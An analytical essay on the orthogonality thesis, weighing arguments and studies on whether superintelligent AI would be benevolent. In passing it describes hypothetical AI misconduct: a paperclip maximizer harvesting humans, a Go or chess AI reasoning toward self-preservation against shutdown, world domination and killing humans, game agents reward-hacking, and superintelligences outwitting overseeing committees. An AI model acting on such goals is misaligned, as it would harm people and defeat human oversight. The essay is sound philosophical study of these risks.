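# Does intelligence imply benevolence? What the orthogonality thesis refutes and what it leaves open

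## The claim and the thesis that answers it

Many people expect that a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human being, would also be good. If they are right, its builders can put all their effort into making it intelligent. The usual reply is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom put into its standard form in 2012. It holds, roughly, that a mind of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, so high intelligence doesn't guarantee good intentions. This reply works well against some versions of the expectation but not at all against others, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from people not saying which version they mean.

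*Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a blog commentary, traces the expectation to how people see intelligent humans, from whom they also expect some wisdom and benevolence. In *Solace* (2025), Alan D. Thompson states the inference outright: "the smarter someone is, the kinder they tend to be". Thompson worked with gifted children and their families before turning to AI, and he offers the essay as comfort to anyone who fears superintelligence.

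### What people expect of a clever machine

Other people reason as Thompson does. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), Myers and Everett tested for this reasoning among ordinary people in nine pre-registered studies with 3,895 participants, most of them British. In one study, 695 people read about either a man called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI. They were told to accept supposed expert ratings that placed the character extremely high or very low, on intelligence for some readers and on morality for others. Those who read about intelligence rated the intelligent characters as more moral than the unintelligent ones. The difference accounted for about 12% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained (a partial eta squared of 0.116). In a second study, with 739 people, some readers first rated an unintelligent Tom or OmegaAI and then learned that a breakthrough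 had made the character superhumanly intelligent. Morality ratings rose for both, and by 0.89 points more for the machine, on a seven-point scale.

Because "moral" is a loose word, participants may have meant only that a smarter machine would know the rules better. Myers and Everett therefore repeated the experiment with 353 people and more precise terms. They defined intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. Three questions on moral competence covered whether the character knows our norms, can foresee good and bad outcomes, and can justify what it did. Three more on moral motivation covered whether it cares about avoiding harm, helping others, and fairness. High intelligence raised both scores, with a very large effect on competence (a partial eta squared of 0.50) and a smaller but still substantial effect on motivation (0.16).

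In a before-and-after version with 362 people, boosting the machine's intelligence raised the moral motivation people attributed to it by 1.07 standard deviations, about twice the increase for Tom (0.56). In the last study, 365 people said directly how much the boost would change each trait. This time they expected moral motivation to rise by nearly the same amount for the machine (0.92 standard deviations) and for Tom (0.89).

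Greater intelligence increased trust, at least in the machine, but did not reliably reduce perceived danger. Participants in the last study expected the boosted machine to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Those in the before-and-after version rated it very slightly less dangerous, and two other studies found no effect on perceived danger. People seem able to believe that a more intelligent machine would have better intentions and could still do more damage.

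These are reactions to short fictional descriptions, and nobody had to act on them. Myers and Everett describe their participants as resisting the orthogonality thesis, while allowing that this falls short of rejecting it outright. But participants were asked what they expected, not whether an intelligent machine *must* be good. Expecting a smarter machine to be kinder, other things equal, is consistent with the thesis.

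### Knowing and caring

The split between competence and motivation follows an old distinction between knowing what is right and caring about it. A competent swindler knows that the victim will suffer, that the neighbors would condemn the scheme, and what a decent person would do instead. This knowledge is part of the swindler's skill, but the swindler has no wish to do the right thing.

The same could be true of a machine. In Bostrom's standard example, a superintelligence wants only to maximize the number of paperclips in the universe, and takes humans apart for raw material. Dung grants in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that such a machine might give the best available answers to ethical questions and write excellent ethics papers. It would still want paperclips, though it could ask whether they are worth wanting. Answering "no" and changing its goals would normally mean fewer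 paperclips, so its current goal gives it no reason to change them.

Thompson's evidence about AI mostly concerns knowing what is right. It includes scores on the Defining Issues Test, which grades how people reason about moral dilemmas. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, scored 55.68, compared with 50 for a boy with an IQ of 170 and an average of 44.1 for university students. Thompson interprets this as a sign that goodness emerges as models are scaled up. But the test measures reasoning about dilemmas, so a machine with no interest in anyone's welfare could have produced the same score.

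A machine that has the goal of helping people but misunderstands what helps them will do harm, so greater intelligence does provide part of what good conduct requires. But benevolence, in the sense used here, requires that the good of others, including humans, be one of the machine's final goals, with enough weight to govern what it does.

### What the thesis says

Bostrom (2012) states the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He adds that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, so the thesis can be pictured as a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where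 every point stands for an agent that could exist.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", or instrumental intelligence for short. A machine whose sole aim is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay could have any level of it. Bostrom avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers define it to require sensible ends. Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom allows that such a man may well be irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning.

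The words "more or less" cover some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. A goal may also have to be connected to an agent's decision-making before it counts as the agent's own, and that takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. An intelligent mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. These exceptions don't show that intelligence brings goodness, because none of them rules out a highly intelligent mind with an appalling goal.

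Stuart Armstrong, then Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, is blunter about the exceptions in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), where he says the thesis, "taken literally, is false". He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence ("I want to be much less efficient!") and goals so complicated that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to look up each time. This leaves a narrower thesis: "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals". Armstrong also no longer says that intelligence and goals vary freely. His thesis is about which agents are possible, and does not imply that intelligence and goals change independently over time. For machines that humans could actually build, he defends a still weaker claim, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's possible goals.

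A third treatment is Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. It separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that, since making paperclips is a manageable task, the space of possible designs includes an agent that makes paperclips because it wants them. The strong form adds that this agent need not be "twisted or complicated or inefficient".

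Yudkowsky supports the addition with a thought experiment. Suppose aliens offered humanity a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and they would remember to eat, do science and keep the factories running. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way without being paid. The strong form would be false if such an agent needed a blind spot to keep it from seeing how pointless paperclips are, and if that blind spot made it less intelligent.

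The "no extra difficulty" of the strong form applies to the agent's thinking, not to how hard the agent would be to build or whether anyone would want to build it. Yudkowsky is explicit that the claim has the form "there exists at least one possible agent such that...", and that it covers nice machines as well as nasty ones. The strong form removes only one reason for optimism, the hope that a machine with bad goals would be too handicapped to matter.

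### Four claims that sound alike

"Smart machines will be good" can mean several things, and the differences lie in words like "all", "most" and "if".

- Every possible superintelligence is benevolent. Call this the necessity claim.
- Superintelligences are likely to be benevolent, or become more so as intelligence rises, though there may be exceptions. This is the tendency claim.
- AI systems trained on human-made data will acquire human values, benevolent ones included. This is the inheritance claim.
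- Every superintelligence is benevolent *if* certain views about morality are true. The usual ones are moral realism (there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants), the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent agent would find those truths out, and motivational internalism (sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it).

The orthogonality thesis contradicts the necessity claim. If a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is possible, then not every possible superintelligence is benevolent. The thesis does not contradict the tendency claim, as a thought experiment with a thousand machines shows.

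Suppose people build 1,000 superintelligences, and 990 of them turn out benevolent. The other ten have different goals, such as counting sand or making paperclips. The necessity claim is false, because a single exception is enough to refute it. The tendency claim is true, because a machine picked at random has a 99% chance of being benevolent. The orthogonality thesis is also true. The ten are examples of the possibility it describes, and the 990 do not count against it, because it does not imply that benevolent machines would be rare.

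The thesis would be just as true if the numbers were swapped, with ten benevolent and 990 not. It could be true even if all 1,000 were benevolent, because it is about the minds that could exist, not just the ones that get built. Since it fits all of these outcomes equally well, it can't be used to predict which one will happen.

The tendency claim conflates two ideas, that most superintelligences would be benevolent and that benevolence rises with intelligence. A rate of 990 in 1,000 shows the second only if the rate is lower among less intelligent machines. If 99% of those are benevolent too, then intelligence has contributed nothing, and the cause is something else, perhaps the people who built them. Even a true tendency claim doesn't settle whether to worry, because the other ten superintelligences might be reason enough.

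The same logic applies to humans, as the case of Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed people with mail bombs, shows. Armstrong lists him among scientists whose conduct suggests that high intelligence does little to shape ethics. Thompson, who gives Kaczynski's IQ as 167, considers him a rare exception and attributes his conduct to early trauma. One such person is enough to refute the claim that the very intelligent must be good, but is almost no evidence against the claim that they tend to be good. A count of cases would be more useful for testing that second claim. Thompson shifts between the two claims, writing "tend to be" in one place and calling intelligence and goodness "inseparable" in another.

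The inheritance claim covers only machines produced by a particular kind of training. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, says that the orthogonality thesis "does not apply" to language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge from the text they learn from. Even if they do, a language model with human values is just one possible agent, one point on the graph, and is consistent with the thesis. Heylighen also argues that an intelligence without such absorbed values would be overwhelmed by the number of possibilities it had to consider. This second argument does challenge the thesis, because if it were right, some combinations of high intelligence and strange goals would be unworkable.

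Stating the thesis is not enough to refute the conditional claim. If the views about morality do imply that every superintelligence is benevolent, then those views and the thesis cannot all be true. A philosopher who is confident of the views will reject the thesis, and quoting Bostrom's definition to them only restates what they reject.

### From possible to likely

Sasha Cooper argues in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that people who advocate AI safety work often slide from claiming that something is possible to claiming that it is likely. Cooper calls this a motte-and-bailey, which means defending a modest claim when challenged and then returning to a more ambitious one. The modest claim is that high intelligence could go with almost any goal. A stronger claim is that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI, which Cooper finds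 plausible but thinks needs its own evidence. The strongest claim is that intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship, so machines with acceptable goals are extremely unlikely.

That last position fails even if one grants it the statistics. Say that intelligence really did carry no information about goals. Then

P(benevolent | superintelligent) = P(benevolent),

and the number on the right could be 0.99 or 0.0001. To reach near-certain disaster one has to add that machines get their goals as if by lottery, from a space of possible goals in which very few are compatible with human survival. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who is himself pessimistic about AI, pointed out in the comments on Cooper's post that human programmers do not sample that space at random.

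Some published wordings of the thesis make it easy to mistake a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible for a claim about which are likely. Many people who know the word "orthogonal" from statistics take it to mean "uncorrelated". Bostrom uses "freely vary" to mean that every combination is possible, but it is easy to read as saying that intelligence and goals show no trend. Armstrong's abstract describes Bostrom's thesis as the idea that goals and intelligence levels "are independent of each other". Cooper also objects to "extremely little constraint", which Cooper thinks suggests that all goals are about equally likely. Byrnes replied that a constraint is about what gets ruled out, and he is surely right about the meaning of the word.

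Bostrom also remarks that it would be "easier to create an AI with simple goals" than one with human-like values. The problem is that this remark is about what is easy to build, which bears directly on what is likely, while the surrounding argument is about what is possible.

The charge applies more to readers of the two papers than to the papers themselves, because both papers also contain the correction. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or a human-respecting one. He then lists ways to predict what goals such a machine would have, such as knowing what its designers were aiming for. Armstrong writes that the relevance of the thesis for AI designers is "mainly limited to a warning".

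It is hard to say how many readers hold the stronger reading. In one of Cooper's polls, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In another, worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options about mere possibility. The polls leave the number very uncertain, and Cooper guessed that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who know the thesis hold the stronger reading. Byrnes doubted that the mistake is common and noted that the usual case for AI risk has other premises. Cooper answered that the worry was about non-experts, who also choose careers and give money. One reader wrote that until then they had thought the thesis was the main reason researchers were concerned.

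Even careful authors can misstate what the thesis implies. Myers and Everett write that the thesis allows for a positive correlation between how intelligent agents are and how morally aligned they are. Soon afterwards they write that, given the thesis, knowing how intelligent an AI is "should provide no diagnostic information about that agent's goals". But if there is a correlation, intelligence does provide such information, even if something else, such as the safety training Myers and Everett credit, causes the good behavior.

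Other recent work distinguishes the two. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) says only that high intelligence "doesn't guarantee" any particular final goals. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that a genius paperclip maximizer is logically possible but disputes that realistic training, self-modification and competition would leave its goal intact.

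Armstrong wrote a paper against the necessity claim because he kept meeting the argument that any sufficiently intelligent being would have to behave morally, and found it "surprisingly common". Cooper concludes that the orthogonality thesis, properly understood, is so weak that it has almost no practical relevance, which would be fair if nobody believed the necessity claim.

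## "Any superintelligence must be benevolent"

Some people who hold the necessity claim think goodness follows from logic. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, compares ethics with geometry. No machine, however intelligent and whatever its goals, can square the circle with ruler and compass, because this has been proved impossible. Kornai hopes to bind machines to a moral principle in the same way.

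The principle comes from the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued in 1978 that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of other agents as well as its own. He called this the Principle of Generic Consistency and tried to derive it solely from the fact that agents act for purposes. An agent that acts for a purpose treats that purpose as good by its own standards. It needs freedom and well-being to pursue any purpose, so it must count them as necessary goods and therefore claim a right to them. Its only ground for claiming this right is that it is an agent with purposes. Every other agent has the same ground, so the first agent must grant them the same right or contradict itself.

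On this view, a superintelligence could not consistently reject the principle, because it would have purposes and be able to reason. Kornai writes that the argument, if free of errors, would "trump" the orthogonality thesis for any machine able to follow it. In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) add that relying on rationality has a practical advantage, because they expect a machine's rationality only to increase as it develops, whereas the values people train into it may fade.

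*Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) formalizes Gewirth's argument in a proof assistant, a program that verifies every inference. The conclusion does follow, but only with added premises that Gewirth had left unstated, including, roughly, that whatever is necessarily good from an agent's own point of view ought to come about. A paperclip maximizer could reject that premise. It needs its freedom and will fight for it, but it need not think that anyone has a *duty* to leave it alone. If it never claims a right for itself, it can ignore everyone else's rights without contradicting itself.

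Even if every premise is granted, the proof concludes only that each agent has a right to its freedom and well-being. It doesn't establish what an agent will want or do, so the comparison with geometry fails. A machine that tries to square the circle is bound to fail, though it can still want to, whereas agents violate people's rights every day. Kornai concedes that agents contradict themselves all the time, as people do when they eat cheesecake they know they shouldn't. He proposes that more rational machines would restrain less rational ones. To support this, he wants a further theorem showing that machines that respect the principle have an evolutionary advantage over those that don't, but he calls his remarks on it speculative. Kornai and his two co-authors also leave open whether reason should control a machine's drives or the other way round, and plan to experiment.

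Even if the proof succeeded, it would not establish benevolence. Kornai seeks only enough morality to prevent an existential threat, and does not suppose that the machines would work for humanity's benefit.

### Why the thesis alone refutes nothing

The claim that any superintelligence must be benevolent is false if even one non-benevolent superintelligence is possible, and the orthogonality thesis implies that many are. But someone convinced by Gewirth's argument can conclude that the orthogonality thesis is false instead.

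*Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a paper about governing what AI systems optimize for, argues that intelligence doesn't imply wisdom. It begins with the line "If intelligence implied wisdom, orthogonality would be false," then turns to evidence from cases. Kornai could accept the same sentence but hold that intelligence does imply wisdom, and so conclude that orthogonality is false.

Armstrong wanted partly to shift the burden of proof. In a note at the top of an early draft, he wrote that the paper would succeed if it forced his opponents to give positive arguments. He had in mind people who simply assume that a smart enough AI would figure out the right morality, and it is fair to ask them for arguments. But Gewirth did give a positive argument, so defending the thesis against his followers requires a positive argument for it.

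### Imagining a paperclip maximizer

Bostrom mostly asks readers to imagine counterexamples. Besides the sand-counter and the paperclip maximizer, he says, one can "easily conceive" of an AI whose only goal is to calculate the decimal places of pi forever. He also suggests why people resist the idea, using an illustration from Yudkowsky. Old science fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a monster from space carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist probably never asked whether a giant bug would find a woman attractive. Someone who expects every advanced mind to care about people may likewise be assuming that nonhuman minds share human motives.

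Being able to imagine a superintelligent paperclip maximizer undermines the intuition that any superintelligence must be benevolent, but it doesn't show that such an AI is possible. People could also imagine squaring the circle, and many tried to do it. They could imagine it because they left out the details that make it impossible. Someone who pictures an AI surrounded by paperclip factories also leaves out much, including how the AI thinks.

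So conceiving of something is better evidence that it is possible when the design is more detailed. Armstrong's argument improves on Bostrom's examples in this respect, because it starts with an agent with an exact mathematical definition.

### AIXI

The agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a formal model of universal intelligence. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes how it works. At each step, AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It isn't told what kind of environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to the simpler ones. An environment whose shortest description is ten bits longer than another's gets about a thousandth of the weight.

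A policy is a rule for what to do after any possible history of actions and observations. At the start, AIXI scores each policy π like this:

score(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

The sum runs over all the environments ν. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest description of ν, and V(π, ν) is the expected total discounted reward from following policy π in ν. AIXI follows the policy with the highest score. It learns by giving less weight to environments that predicted its observations badly.

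Armstrong relies on the fact that AIXI's formula includes a reward but doesn't specify what the reward is for. Anyone can turn a measurable goal into a reward signal, for example by giving a reward for each new paperclip, without changing the rest of AIXI. Armstrong describes a second ideal agent, a supercomputer outside the universe that predicts the future from the laws of physics and advises an obedient agent inside the universe on how to achieve whatever goal that agent has.

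Armstrong calls AIXI the "theoretically best agent there is" among those that maximize reward. Leike and Hutter later showed that this claim depends on how one measures simplicity, because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. They constructed a "dogmatic" choice of language that gives great weight to a world in which any departure from some fixed routine brings zero reward forever. AIXI then sticks to the routine unless it expects almost no reward from doing so, and so never finds out whether departing would really end its rewards. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) likewise notes that with bad enough starting assumptions AIXI will never come to act optimally.

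These results mean that AIXI is not the best possible agent in any absolute sense, but they do much less harm to Armstrong's argument. The bad weightings affect AIXI's beliefs about the world, so they would impair a benevolent AIXI as badly as one rewarded for making paperclips. Armstrong needs only a version of AIXI that remains highly intelligent when someone changes its reward.

AIXI is an awkward example because it doesn't really pursue paperclips. According to Yudkowsky, a computable variant called AIXI-tl can only have goals defined as functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. If a camera counts the paperclips, tampering with the camera serves the goal as well as making more paperclips does. Armstrong's draft says that AIXI's methods work for whatever "utility function" one plugs in, while the published paper more accurately says "reward signal". *Value Under Ignorance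 in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has since extended AIXI to a general class of utility functions, but still defines them for an agent that knows the world through its history of actions and observations.

Armstrong's counterexample could also be an agent that wants only a high number on its reward channel. Like a paperclip maximizer, it isn't benevolent, because its final goals don't include anyone's good.

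### From the ideal agent to a physical one

AIXI is incomputable, so no program could carry out its calculation exactly. Defenders of the necessity claim can reply that they meant minds that could exist in this universe.

Armstrong's next step is a thought experiment. Give an AIXI-like super-agent some goal G, and have it design an ordinary machine that could run in our world and would pursue G. The super-agent would produce the most effective machine it could. It doesn't matter that the designer is impossible, he argues, because the machine isn't. To deny the thesis, someone has to believe that for some goal G:

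- no efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world;
- a being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one;
- a human society that badly wanted to design one would fail, even with a million years and vast resources;
- a rich human society that was highly motivated to achieve G itself could not do so;
- no alien society could do any better;
- no pattern of reinforcement learning (training by reward) could produce a highly efficient intelligence that pursues G;
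- no evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one either.

Armstrong calls these "extraordinarily strong claims". But he also says that the later ones follow from the first, so anyone who already believes the first has little reason to be troubled by the rest. The thought experiment has the same limitation, because a super-agent searching every possible design will find an efficient machine with goal G only if one exists.

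The claim about a rich human society is the most useful because history provides evidence about it. Human societies have pursued conquest and extermination with great efficiency, and Armstrong is willing to treat a society as a kind of algorithm. But this is evidence only up to a certain level of capability. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes a superintelligence as more capable than large organizations of humans, so by that standard a human society would not be one.

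However, Armstrong's list understates what a defender of the necessity claim must believe. It covers only what follows from denying the thesis for a single goal. If every possible superintelligence is benevolent, the whole list must hold for every goal that isn't benevolent, from revenge to calculating pi.

Yudkowsky points out that researchers can already specify agents that would be extremely capable if they had absurd amounts of computing power, and that the goal can be chosen freely in all of these designs. The simplest ones can't modify themselves, so one could still hope that self-reflection would lead to better goals. But by 2017 researchers had also described agents that reflect on themselves and keep their goals, though the computing time they need grows impractically fast (roughly doubly exponentially in the size of the propositions they consider). Yudkowsky argues that someone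 who thinks all real AIs will end up valuing all sapient life has to claim that these designs can be made efficient for protecting life but not for making paperclips.

Nobody has proved that an efficient paperclip maximizer is possible, and this seems to be the crux. But a paperclip maximizer and an agent with a different goal both have to predict the consequences of their actions and search for good plans, and it is hard to see why a shortcut that works for one should fail for the other.

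Heylighen comes close to offering a reason. He points out that classical decision theory assumes knowledge and values are separate, so it is unsurprising that agents based on the theory separate them too. In evolved intelligence, he argues, the two are linked, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may well be true of organisms, but the orthogonality thesis requires only one workable design in which knowledge and values are separate. The values that evolve for survival also include hunger and fear, which sharks have without being benevolent. If every intelligence had to have values of that kind, some strange minds would be impossible, but many selfish ones would still be possible.

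### Machines that people could build

Showing that a superintelligence that isn't benevolent is physically possible would be enough to refute the claim that any superintelligence must be benevolent. But some people claim only that any superintelligence *humans build* will be good, and Armstrong also argues against this narrower claim.

Armstrong argues that if people can build AI at all, they can presumably build one with any goal that some human being has had, if only by copying that person's brain. Those goals range from a saint's to a serial killer's. To widen the range further, he notes that a person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost anything, and is no less intelligent for it. One could build the same threat into a machine, in which a simple component checks progress toward a goal G and threatens to erase a clever component if it doesn't work hard enough. Armstrong uses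 a loose definition, on which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, so the whole machine has goal G even if the clever component's final goal is only to survive.

Armstrong thinks the orthogonality thesis is most vulnerable for superhuman machines, because the process that produces them might lead only to certain goals. This could happen through "incompleteness", where large categories of goals are out of reach, or "convergence", where all superintelligences built by humans end up with one of a small set of goals. Convergence would have to happen even when the builders tried to prevent it, as builders with immoral goals certainly would. Armstrong admits that his arguments work less well against incompleteness. Incompleteness would contradict the thesis, but it would make benevolence necessary only if every goal that isn't benevolent were out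 of reach.

His best argument against the necessity claim involves an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. If a human-level AI with goal G has access to an oracle, it can ask which of its options would best achieve G, then take that option. Together they form a superintelligent agent with goal G. A defender of the necessity claim could answer that anything intelligent enough to be an oracle would refuse to help with a goal like murder. But that would mean nobody could ever build a superhuman predictor without scruples, even though every superintelligence must be able to predict the results of actions.

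The other arguments are weaker. A committee of human-level AIs could supervise a superintelligence and keep it working toward G, but Armstrong concedes that a vastly superhuman machine might trick any committee. One could promise a benevolent AI a great reward for serving G for a day, switch it off that evening, and start again in the morning with a fresh copy. Or one could give an AI goals inside a game and trade favors in the game for advice about the real world. He acknowledges that such tricks may or may not work.

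Armstrong concludes that anyone who denies the thesis must hold that all of them fail. They must believe that people with goal G could build a superintelligence but never one that shared G, and that no superintelligence could end up with G by accident. They must also believe that nobody could build an oracle or put a superintelligence's planning ability to another use, because the machine would always outwit its overseers and always develop goals about the real world. A program that did some task when it expected to keep running could not be made to do the same task just before being switched off, and no undiscovered method would work. Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely for machines that people could build, not to have proved it.

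### Training by reward

Dung argues from how people already build AI. Most leading systems go through some form of reinforcement learning, in which developers specify a reward function and training adjusts the system to earn more reward. Dung notes that developers can train a system to excel at almost any reward function, as long as the rewards are not too rare to learn from. Large and sophisticated models can learn to maximize something as simple as a video game score. Some game-playing systems have found exploits that let them collect points indefinitely by moving in circles, and their skill at getting reward didn't lead them to anything more worthwhile.

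If the reward function is the system's goal, this looks like an example of the orthogonality thesis. In AIXI, the two are the same by definition. In a trained system they may differ, because training strengthens whatever tendencies earned reward. For example, suppose developers reward a robot for finding the exit of a maze, and the exit always has a green door during training. The robot may learn to look for green doors instead. Dung asks readers to assume that such systems have goals, in a thin sense in which a goal is just a pattern in behavior, and says that the reward function then seems to determine the goal. The robot example shows that it might not. This weakens the claim that developers can give a system any goal they like. But since looking for green doors isn't benevolence, it doesn't support the claim that any superintelligence must be benevolent.

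Dung also leaves open whether only some reward functions can train a system to handle the wide range of complex real-world tasks that a superintelligence can. Rewarding a system for counting sand, for example, might never teach it chemistry or politics. If so, some reward functions could not produce a superintelligence, which would indirectly put some limits on its goals. He adds that his argument may not extend to systems trained in other ways, some of which may not have goals at all.

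Broad ability may require varied and difficult training, which would narrow the range of goals such training could produce. But a reward for completing whatever task comes next is as varied as the tasks are, and it need not involve caring about anyone. The necessity claim requires that only benevolent goals can produce broad ability. Dung similarly says that undermining the orthogonality thesis requires showing that a system must have certain final goals before it can have, or learn, certain abilities. Gewirth's argument doesn't show this, because Gewirth starts with an agent that can already reason and asks what that agent is committed to.

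### The exceptions that remain

Some combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, or close to it. Yudkowsky excludes goals about the agent's own intelligence, goals too complicated to use, and goals that nobody could make progress on, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. He also excludes goals that dictate the agent's reasons, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips.

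These exceptions would show that any superintelligence must be benevolent only if they covered every goal that isn't benevolent, and they cover hardly any. They don't cover calculating pi, for example, because that goal is simple, it doesn't refer to the agent's intelligence or its reasons, and an agent can always make progress on it.

The limit on complexity, if anything, works against benevolence. Human welfare is a much more complicated goal than making paperclips, so a limit strict enough to matter would exclude it long before it excluded paperclips. Yudkowsky also reports a possibility that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano takes seriously but doesn't consider the most likely. Perhaps only some goals can stay stable in a powerful AI that reflects on and retrains itself, because it can check its retraining only against direct functions of its sense data. If human-friendly goals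 are not among them, the orthogonality thesis and the necessity claim are both false.

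## "Real intelligence includes questioning one's goals"

AIXI can never question whether its reward is worth having, because nothing in its formula allows for it. People often question their goals. Someone raised to count grains of sand might one day wonder what the counting was for, and stop. A machine that could never do this seems to lack something, perhaps intelligence.

Müller and Cannon (2021) base an objection on this idea in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They argue that the usual case for AI as an existential risk, a threat to the survival of humanity, depends on using "intelligence" in two different senses. They don't claim that every superintelligence would be good.

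### Two senses of "intelligence"

They reconstruct the case as two premises and a conclusion:

- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
- So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The prediction that a superintelligence would escape control concerns general intelligence, which is roughly human ability across all domains, but much greater. The other premise, the orthogonality thesis, concerns instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to whatever ends one has. An argument fails if a word changes meaning between its premises, as in "Feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so there are no black feathers."

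General intelligence presumably includes instrumental intelligence, so a superintelligence would have both. Müller and Cannon answer that the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part of the machine's intelligence. The rest might include the ability to examine goals and reject bad ones.

They therefore try to restate the argument with a single sense of the word. If it means general intelligence throughout, the thesis says that a machine could think better than people about everything, ethics included, and still want only paperclips. Müller and Cannon see four ways this might happen:

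- The machine is unable to reflect on its goals.
- It is able to, but wouldn't.
- It reflects on its goals but never revises them.
- It revises its goals but doesn't act on the new ones.

They find all four implausible because humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. But this shows only that a general intelligence can do so. The orthogonality thesis requires just one possible general intelligence that doesn't. Some very clever people, for example, have thought hard about a terrible goal and kept it.

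### The Go-playing machine

Müller and Cannon then try using "intelligence" in the instrumental sense throughout. They grant that a machine could have instrumental intelligence to a superhuman degree, and some machines already do within narrow limits. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beats the best human players but threatens nobody, since it has no information about the world beyond the board. A dangerous machine would have to take more of the world into account. They borrow an example from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, in which a computer has the goal of maximizing its chess performance. It works out that more computing power and a secure electricity supply would help, and it may conclude that killing all humans is the safest course.

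They argue that stepping outside a task to see what else is relevant is a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep redefining the problem as the battle changes. An adult playing chess with a small child also steps outside the task by deciding to let the child win, because the point is for both to enjoy the game. They ask why a machine that can discover that electricity matters to chess couldn't also discover that some things matter more than chess.

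Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go player called AlphaGo+++ and list fourteen thoughts it might have. People who worry about AI readily credit it with four of them: that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose, that it can't win if someone turns it off, that dominating the world would improve its chances, and that killing all humans would too.

The same people, according to Müller and Cannon, treat the other ten thoughts as out of its reach. Six are about morality:

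- winning by superior play is more honorable than winning by bribery;
- the machine is responsible for its actions;
- world domination may involve suffering and the violation of rights;
- killing all humans has negative utility;
- keeping a promise is better than breaking it;
- stabbing people hurts them, so the machine should avoid it.

The remaining four thoughts are about goals in general: that some things are more important than winning at Go, that some goals are better than others, that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, and that maximal overall utility is better than minimal. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why the machine should have the first four thoughts and none of the other ten.

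The line is less arbitrary than it looks, because several of the ten thoughts mix facts with evaluations. A machine that plans to outwit humans needs to know that stabbing hurts them, which is a fact about human bodies, but the claim that it should therefore avoid stabbing anyone is an evaluation. The four thoughts that everyone grants the machine are all about what would help it win.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, points out that "accessible" is ambiguous here. It can mean that the machine can consider whether a thought is true, or that it can also conclude that the thought *is* true. A superintelligence can consider anything that people can, including all fourteen thoughts. But it might not accept them all, since intelligence also helps one avoid false beliefs, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.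 For a machine whose only goal is to win at Go, Häggström says, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so killing all humans would have exactly zero utility if it left the number of wins unchanged.

This is too quick, since Müller and Cannon presumably meant utility by some standard other than the machine's own. But Häggström also considers independent standards, such as the world's total pleasure minus its suffering. The machine could agree that killing everyone would lower that total and do it anyway, because it cares about Go and not about the total. (He makes an exception in case there are moral truths that move whoever knows them.)

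### What happens when a machine examines its goal

Häggström also answers the four options one by one. A superintelligence must be able to reflect on its goals, because by definition it can do whatever human minds can. It must also act on its goals, including any revised ones, because a machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open whether it *would* reflect on its final goals. Humans seem to benefit from reflecting on their goals now and then, and they do it more than other animals, so perhaps a superintelligence would do it even more. But he calls this a wild extrapolation, and the answer may depend on how people design the machine.

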